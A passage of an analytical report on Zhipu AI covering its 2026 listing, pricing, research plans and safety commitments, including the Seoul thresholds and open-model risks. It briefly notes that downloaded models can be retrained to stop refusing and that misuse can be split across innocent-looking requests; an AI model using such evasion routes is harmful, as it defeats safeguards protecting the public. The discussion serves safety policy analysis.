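A company records a share award at the shares' estimated value on the day it grants them, and spreads that cost over the time the recipient has to stay. The 157 million yuan is therefore mostly an accounting cost, and Zhipu probably paid very little of it in cash. Any shares Zhipu awarded Liu before the listing would have been worth many times their recorded value by June 2026. Qi's headline puts his pay at nearly a fifth of the company's revenue, but the correct figure is 21.7%.

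## What Liu has said in public, and the safety commitments Zhipu has signed

Liu's best-documented public remarks date from 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu listed. He gave a speech at the Hong Kong exchange, a written statement to Cyberport and an interview to Bloomberg Television. He discussed the company's long-term aim, its prices and its attitude to profit. None of the reported remarks concerns safety. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie have spoken for Zhipu on that subject.

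### The listing speech and the Cyberport statement

Liu said at the ceremony that Zhipu had aimed since its founding to make machines think like humans, according to Wang (2026) in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*. He added that the company would keep exploring new large models in pursuit of AGI.

The aim of making machines think like humans is broad enough to cover everything the company has done, from knowledge graphs to language models, so its change of method does not contradict Liu. But that breadth also makes his remark weak evidence of what the founders planned in 2019, and he made it to investors who had just bought shares in an AGI company. A 2019 document stating the same aim would be much better evidence.

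Liu also said in a speech that Z, the company's initial and the last letter of the alphabet, represents an ultimate state, which Zhipu hoped to reach in intelligence. The source is Taibo's *The first stock of global big models, Zhipu Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026), which reads like a machine translation of a Chinese news report, so the exact words are unreliable. He clearly gave the speech, though, because another report includes nearly the same sentence from it. In Taibo's version, Liu calls it an honour for Zhipu to stand at a "historic starting point" as a representative of Chinese large models. An AFP story in The Star, *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026), has "historic juncture" instead.

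Z is also the first letter of "Zhipu", and Liu's explanation was probably an afterthought. Five months later, the company announced a plan to rename itself Z.AI.

In Taibo's version, Liu described the listing as the first time a general large-model company had entered the public market. Zhipu listed one day before its Shanghai rival MiniMax, which followed on 9 January. The claim depends on counting only companies whose main business is models, because Alibaba and Baidu both develop large models and had been public for years.

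Liu's statement in Cyberport's press release is mostly thanks. Zhipu had moved into the technology park in 2025, and the Hong Kong government, which owns the park, had chosen it as one of the "key enterprises" it tries to attract. Liu thanked Cyberport and the government for their foresight and support, and credited Cyberport with helping Zhipu reach international capital and skilled staff. He mentioned the company's plans only in the last sentence, saying that Zhipu would keep working at the frontier of AGI and supply its models to 千行百業, a stock phrase for the whole economy. Press officers often draft statements like this one, so it is weaker evidence of Liu's own thinking than the interview.

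### Prices and profit

Investors were lukewarm about companies like Zhipu on the day of the interview. Its shares opened at HK$120 and closed at HK$131.50, up 13.2%, a modest gain compared with the recent debuts of Chinese chipmakers. Cha's Bloomberg report, *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*, quotes a fund manager who thought that chip companies had a more measurable market and clearer government support. Model developers also faced price wars in China.

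Liu presented the low prices as an advantage abroad. "The Chinese market is hyper-competitive, which naturally drags prices down to these levels," he told Bloomberg, adding that users in other countries would recognise the value. The Star reported his prediction that prices and performance would reach "a state of equilibrium" once competition had run its course. He also said the computing costs of AI development were gradually falling.

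The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives a bolder version, quoting Liu as saying that "a price point one-seventh of rivals gives us a clear advantage". It also reports a prediction that American AI companies would have to give up profit to compete on price, as Chinese ones already did. Neither remark appears in Cha or The Star. CGTN uses the same fraction in its own comparison of Zhipu's coding subscription, which starts at 20 yuan a month, with Anthropic's Claude. The quotation may be a summary put in quotation marks, or Liu may have said it in a part of the interview that Cha and The Star left out. Cha's wording is safer to quote because Bloomberg conducted the interview.

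Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription a month after the interview, and in April it charged 8% to 17% more for its new GLM-5.1 model, according to AlgeriaTech (2026), a technology news site.

The subscription had 150,000 paying developers in late 2025, and by the annual results, after the first price increase, the number had grown by more than 60%. This fits Liu's argument that users would see the value, and makes it less likely that low prices were the main attraction. But it is weak evidence about foreign users. CGTN counted subscribers in 184 countries, but Zhipu earned only 11.6% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2025.

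Liu was right about the cost of a given amount of computing work, which by Zhipu's own account fell steeply in 2026. But the company's research spending was about a third higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, presumably because it did much more with the cheaper computing.

CGTN also reports that Liu did not consider profitability a priority and wanted the company to concentrate on advancing AGI. It puts Zhipu's cash at 2.55 billion yuan, enough for less than ten months of research at the early 2025 rate of spending. Zhipu could give profit a lower priority only while investors kept supplying money, as they did in the listing and again in July. If Caixin Global is right that Liu handles "capital operations", raising that money was largely his job.

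Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter *Hello China Tech*, told AFP that neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was likely to make a profit soon. Zhao thought profitability would require much lower computing costs and far more demand to spread those costs over. Zhipu has since had considerably lower computing costs and considerably more demand, but it is still losing money.

### Tang's letters

On the day of the listing, Tang announced in a letter to staff that GLM-5 would arrive soon and set the goal of becoming a leading model company internationally in 2026, Wang reports. Two days later he gave a keynote at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liu talked to investors and Tang to researchers that week, which fits Caixin Global's account of their roles, though one week is limited evidence.

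Tang described Zhipu's research aims most fully in another internal letter, on 11 July 2026. The company "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" and would spend two years on frontier research, according to Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI over quick profits*. Liu had said something similar about profit in January. Such pledges were common at the time. A few days before the letter, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had promised to take no salary until his company achieved AGI.

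Tang called the programme "Touch High". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists its four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". The first three would produce systems that do more without a person checking each step, so progress on them makes the fourth harder. For safety research, Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, which examines the calculations inside a model to explain its decisions.

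### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu's main promise on safety is two years older than that letter. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it became one of the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories and summarises what they agreed to. Each company is to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it will measure and limit the most serious risks from its models. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

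1. The company names the severe harms its models might contribute to, and sets a threshold beyond which it would consider the risk intolerable.
2. It assesses each model against the threshold throughout the model's life, from design to use.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If no safeguards can do that, it promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

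A company might, for example, set the limit at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model does this, the company could train it to refuse such requests and test it again. If testers can still get the help, the company has to hold the model back.

The signatories also promised to be open about their approach and to set up governance that makes someone inside each company accountable for carrying it out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also reports that they promised to keep investing in the ability to test models.

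The scheme's weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and no regulator enforces them. Governments and other trusted bodies may advise on the thresholds, but a company that sets them very high can keep its promise without changing anything. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the same announcement but said it would obviously need regulation as well.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments in Seoul, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, pointed out. MiniMax and 01.AI followed nearly nine months later, in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

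Zhang Peng, speaking for Zhipu in the announcement, described safety as a crucial responsibility that comes with AGI and called for strong measures to align AI systems with human values. The records found do not link Liu personally to this or any other safety commitment by the company.

The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes the companies that joined in February 2025 but does not track whether earlier signatories met the deadline. Zhipu's signature therefore shows only that it promised to publish its thresholds.

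### Thresholds and open models

The promise to withhold a dangerous model is especially demanding for Zhipu, because the company lets anyone download many of its models. Zhipu cannot block a user, add a filter or switch the model off once it is on someone else's machine, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. A skilled user can also retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Zhipu therefore has to find the danger before release.

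Tang takes a more favourable view of openness. In a July memo, probably the same letter that announced "Touch High", he argued that frontier AI should remain widely accessible, and that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, notes that the timing was awkward because Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limiting foreign access to the country's best open models.

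Tang's argument has some merit. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they reach only through a company's website, and they may find faults that its developer missed. Defenders can also use it as freely as attackers. Openness works well for faults that someone can fix in time, but much less well for the harms the Seoul thresholds concern, where one successful misuse could be a catastrophe and may leave no chance to correct the fault. Openness also helps Zhipu commercially, since free models attract programmers who may later pay for its cloud service.

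### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months after Seoul, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a state research institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published similar safety commitments backed by 17 companies. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the companies are to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

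Zhipu has not been confirmed as a signatory. AGORA names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds DeepSeek, which leaves 12 of the 17 signatories unnamed. Zhipu is quite likely to be one of them, because it is a prominent developer and had already accepted the Seoul text, which AI Frontiers describes as very similar.

The Chinese text may lack the most important parts of the Seoul commitments, a threshold and a promise to withhold a model. AGORA's summary mentions neither, though a summary this short could easily omit them. If the Chinese text does lack both, it would have added little to what Zhipu had already promised in Seoul.

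### The option to store no data

Zhipu's most recent promise, announced in September 2026, is a "no data retention" option for its cloud platform. Under this option, Zhipu will not store a customer's inputs or the model's answers after processing a request. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) describes this as one of the strictest arrangements from a major Chinese provider.

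The option follows from Zhipu's move from on-premises work to the cloud. A bank that installs a model on its own computers can keep its documents in the building, but cloud customers send their contracts, client records and source code to Zhipu. Xiao Rongmei, a CAICT policy researcher, has warned that a provider might use such material to train a model, which might then reproduce it for someone else, but Zhipu cannot train on text it has deleted.

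Customers largely have to trust Zhipu to carry out the deletion, since they cannot see what happens on its computers. Deletion may also make misuse harder to catch. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can split the job into many innocent-looking requests, and a provider that keeps no records is unlikely to connect them.
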